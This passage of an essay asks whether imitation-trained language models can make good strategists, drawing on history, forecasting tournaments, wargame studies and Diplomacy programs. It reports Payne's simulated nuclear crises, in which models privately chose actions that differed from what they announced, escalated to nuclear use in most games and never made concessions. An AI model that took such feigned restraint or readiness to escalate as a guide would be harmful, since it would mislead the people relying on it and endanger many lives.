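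The people who did know may also have written to defend themselves. After the Second World War, the US Army had former German officers write hundreds of studies of their campaigns under the supervision of Franz Halder, a former chief of the German army's general staff. In many of these studies, the officers blamed Hitler for decisions that the generals had supported. Historians relied on the studies for years before comparing them closely with wartime documents.

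Some of the best-informed people wrote nothing. Genghis Khan left no account of how he planned a campaign, and intelligence services keep their best evidence secret for decades. Failed negotiations are thinly recorded when both governments prefer to forget them.

Hindsight makes writers look wiser than they were. In memoirs written after the disaster of 1812, Armand de Caulaincourt, Napoleon's former ambassador to Russia, describes warning the emperor that the Russians would retreat and rely on the climate to defeat him. Historians describing the months before a war also tend to pick out the signals that proved important, whereas the leaders at the time had to find them among many that meant nothing. A model trained on such histories practices explaining decisions after someone has already selected the important facts.

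### Avoiding blunders and inventing plans

Denoising would help a strategist mainly by preventing blunders. Suppose a campaign depends on 20 decisions, and a commander has a 10% chance of making a serious mistake in each. The commander has only a 12% chance of making no serious mistakes. A model that made a quarter as many mistakes would have a 60% chance. In chess, Maia would repeat roughly a quarter of the worst individual blunders, though nobody knows whether the figure would be similar in war.

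Inventing a winning plan is different, because most people may reject it. In the summer of 1950, North Korean forces pushed the South Korean and American armies into a corner of the peninsula. General Douglas MacArthur proposed landing far behind them at Inchon, where the tides are among the largest in the world and leave miles of mud at low water. Senior officers from Washington preferred a safer landing farther south. MacArthur replied that the enemy would see the same objections and so would not expect an attack there. The landing succeeded on September 15, and his forces retook Seoul within two weeks.

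A vote among experienced officers would probably have chosen the safer beach. That doesn't mean a model should favor bold minority plans, because the bold landing at Gallipoli in 1915 failed, and tens of thousands of Allied soldiers died in the campaign. How often people propose a bold plan is little help in predicting whether it will succeed. A planner has to work out what the enemy can do in response, which is closer to search than to imitation.

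MacArthur's next major decision shows that caution would not have prevented every disaster either. He advanced toward the Chinese border, believing that China would not intervene in force. The CIA also judged intervention improbable that year, and Washington had approved the advance into the North. In November, a large Chinese army drove his forces back. Officials shared MacArthur's error, so a system that imitated official opinion would have made it too.

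Nobody has measured how much historical success came from avoiding blunders and how much from inventing plans. Many wars also went to the side with more money, ships and people, so both kinds of skill account for less of that success. A consistent imitator might outperform many famous commanders if most victories came from making fewer mistakes than the opponent. But if the greatest strategists owed their reputations to plans like Inchon, the imitator could have a better average record than theirs and still never produce a plan of that kind.

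Taking the typical choice may even remove the source of new ideas. In Programmable Mutter, Henry Farrell describes work by Helena Miton and Simon DeDeo on how skills pass from person to person. In their model, most copying errors lead nowhere, but a rare one produces a much better method, and real change depends on these accidents. A text-trained model run at a low temperature discards these useful errors along with the rest.

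An enemy can also prepare for the typical choice. Gray and colleagues built a Diplomacy program by adding search to an imitator. The program got its highest score against six copies of that imitator, because it could predict their orders most accurately. If a government relied on a widely available language model, its opponents could go further by describing the situation to their own copy and seeing what it recommended.

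### Forecasting against people

Political forecasting offers the best direct comparison with human judgment, because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. "Superforecasters" are people who have consistently been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

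ForecastBench is an ongoing test that asks AI systems for probabilities of future events. Some of its questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Others come from data series, such as counts of armed conflicts, share prices and economic statistics. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was the first model to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the platform questions.

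"Indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, so the data are easily compatible with equality. The p-values for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, which are too high to show a difference but don't prove that there is none.

The comparison also depends on superforecasters' predictions from 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions. The institute adjusts for question difficulty but says this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. *The copier line*, a forum analysis, counts only 57 resolved platform questions in the superforecasters' results, compared with 521 from data series.

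Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that improving programs are competing against a human score that is not updated. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, also from the company, reports the forecasters' own complaint that many questions concern weather, sports or finance, where access to data matters more than judgment. They add that with several systems entering every two weeks, one may eventually beat the human score by luck. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute had listed some of the same weaknesses and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026.

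A tournament run by the forecasting website Metaculus avoided the problem of old human scores. From January to April 2026, ten professional forecasters and a team of ten bots answered the same 99 questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. The bot team finished slightly behind, with an average score of −1.25 relative to the professionals and a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A year earlier, the score had been −20.03. However, nine of the ten professionals had a higher total score than every individual bot.

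These results also show that voting helped most in small groups. Metaculus combined different numbers of bots, starting with those that had done best on other questions, and compared each group's median forecast with that of the professionals. The best bot alone scored −4.51, while groups of two to ten did better, at around −2. Beyond ten, the scores got worse, and the median of all 173 bots did clearly worse than the median of the top few. Metaculus attributes this to the lower skill of the bots it added. The bots may also share errors, since many of them use the same few language models and news services.

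In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, calls such tournament placings "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head tests. The author thinks that AIs generally have worse judgment than humans but make up for it by researching faster. For example, Preseen's program read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents to help answer one question.

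These tests measure skill, but they don't show what imitation alone achieves, because the winning programs also search the news, break questions into parts and combine forecasts from several language models that have had a lot of later training. In a method especially relevant to strategy, Preseen is trying to score news pundits' past predictions to decide which pundits to use, according to Hindustan Times. This would weight authors by how often they were right instead of how much they wrote.

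### Forecasting the effects of a decision

A strategist needs to know what will happen if a government acts in a certain way. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute believed that the AI forecasters had since improved but were still worse than top superforecasters at answering these questions.

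Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a decision-maker. Suppose half of all armies are stronger than their opponents. Strong armies attack 80% of the time and weak ones 20% of the time. Strong armies win 70% of their battles and weak ones 30%, whether they attack or defend. The record then looks like this:

| | Share that were strong | Share that won |
|---|---|---|
| Armies that attacked | 80% | 62% |
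| Armies that defended | 20% | 38% |

A model trained on this record would correctly predict that an army about to attack has a 62% chance of winning. A general might conclude that attacking adds 24 percentage points to his chances, when in this example it adds nothing. More battles of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. The record would also need to include each army's strength, which commanders often hide or misjudge.

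Commanders chose their actions for reasons that also affected the outcome, and those reasons can be hidden from the model. The results themselves are reliable, unlike the lucky ones that misled Decision Transformer. Chess leaves much less room for hidden reasons because the model is given the whole position.

### Wargames with national-security experts

Wargames resemble strategic decisions more closely, but they seldom have a correct answer. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts formed 48 teams and advised the US president in two stages, with 21 possible actions in all. After the first stage, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

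The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, with no statistically significant difference, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more capable models therefore resembled the experts less, but the results can't show whether they played better or worse, because Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best action.

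The models also showed little sign of representing different kinds of strategist. When the researchers described all the players on a team as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, the models' choices did not change significantly. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the instructions told them to discuss the options. This suggests that asking a model to answer like Napoleon or Bismarck may not produce better advice. These models are old, though, and newer ones may follow such descriptions better.

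All three models were later trained on people's ratings of their answers, so they did not purely imitate text, but they had no search or planning program. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write out a discussion among the players before choosing, the models became more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts, but they also chose more actions than the experts did.

### Simulated nuclear crises

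Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games over 329 turns, and each model played itself once. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's action, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

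Some scenarios had a deadline, which changed the ranking completely. The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

The last column includes games against itself. With so few games, the exact win rates mean little, and the deadline scenarios differed from the others in more than the deadline. But the games show how an opponent can take advantage of a typical choice. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually said it would show restraint and then did. Its opponents learned to expect this and escalated without fear of a strong response.

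The models could also rely on an opponent's past behavior for too long. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns and then chose a large nuclear attack, which a simulated accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had just predicted a conventional mobilization, citing GPT-5.2's habit of threatening more than it did, which had been a reliable guide until then.

No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly. Nuclear threats or attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only 25% of the time. If human leaders would sometimes have made concessions in the same positions, the models failed to reproduce an important part of statecraft. No people played this game, so we can't tell from the results whether they would have, and a win shows only that one model did better than another under Payne's rules.

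Payne finds support in the games for several classic theories, such as Thomas Schelling's idea that a leader can gain by appearing irrational. He suggests that the models worked out some of this logic from the situation. But Schelling's and Herman Kahn's ideas have been famous for more than half a century, so they were probably in the models' training text. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable. The games may therefore fit the theories because the models learned how people write about nuclear crises, which would be another form of resemblance.

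The models had later training, and the assessment and prediction steps helped them plan somewhat. But they had no program to calculate where a sequence of moves would lead.

### Language models at Diplomacy

Diplomacy has a winner, and people have played it online for years, so it can measure skill. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tested general-purpose language models on the full game, including negotiation, without any special training. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally scored higher, but 6% to 14% of their orders were invalid. None of the opponents were human, so a high score shows only that a model outplayed a small model.

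The models could play much better than they usually did. One small model ordered 59% of its units to stay where they were, which often wastes a turn. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the training text contains little about Diplomacy strategy. They rewrote the instructions to require attacks, and the share fell to 24%. Devstral-Small, playing France with the new instructions, won nine games out of ten instead of three. The models improved without further training, but only because people already knew what they were doing wrong.

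The strongest evidence from games against people comes from systems that added planning. Gray and colleagues trained their imitator on 46,148 online games, some with negotiation and some without, using only the moves of players with above-average ratings. With search, the program scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people, where the average player scores 14.3%. They didn't test the imitator alone against people. *DipLLM* (2025) instead trains a language model specifically for the version without messages. The model averaged 23.0% against other programs, where an equal share would again be 14.3%, but this doesn't show how it would do against people.

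In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) built Cicero, the program that negotiated with people. They first trained a language model to imitate messages from 40,408 games. They then used a planning program, trained partly by self-play, to choose Cicero's moves and set the goals of its messages. Experts judged messages from three versions in 126 situations, which makes the contribution of each part easier to see.

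| Version of the language model | Consistent with the board | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 62% | 21% | 8.02 |
| With the state of the game | 84% | 29% | 7.94 |
| With the state of the game and a plan | 87% | 37% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts human messages, so lower is better. Giving the model a plan hardly changed its perplexity but nearly doubled the share of high-quality messages. A model can therefore imitate how diplomats write almost as well without a plan, but its messages are much less likely to be good.

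In a league where it faced 82 people, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, according to Meta. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) later found that Cicero beats the average human player and makes better strategic decisions. But players in that study thought people communicated more openly and cooperated more than Cicero did. Cicero's advantage seems to come mainly from choosing better moves, which it did not learn to do by imitation alone.
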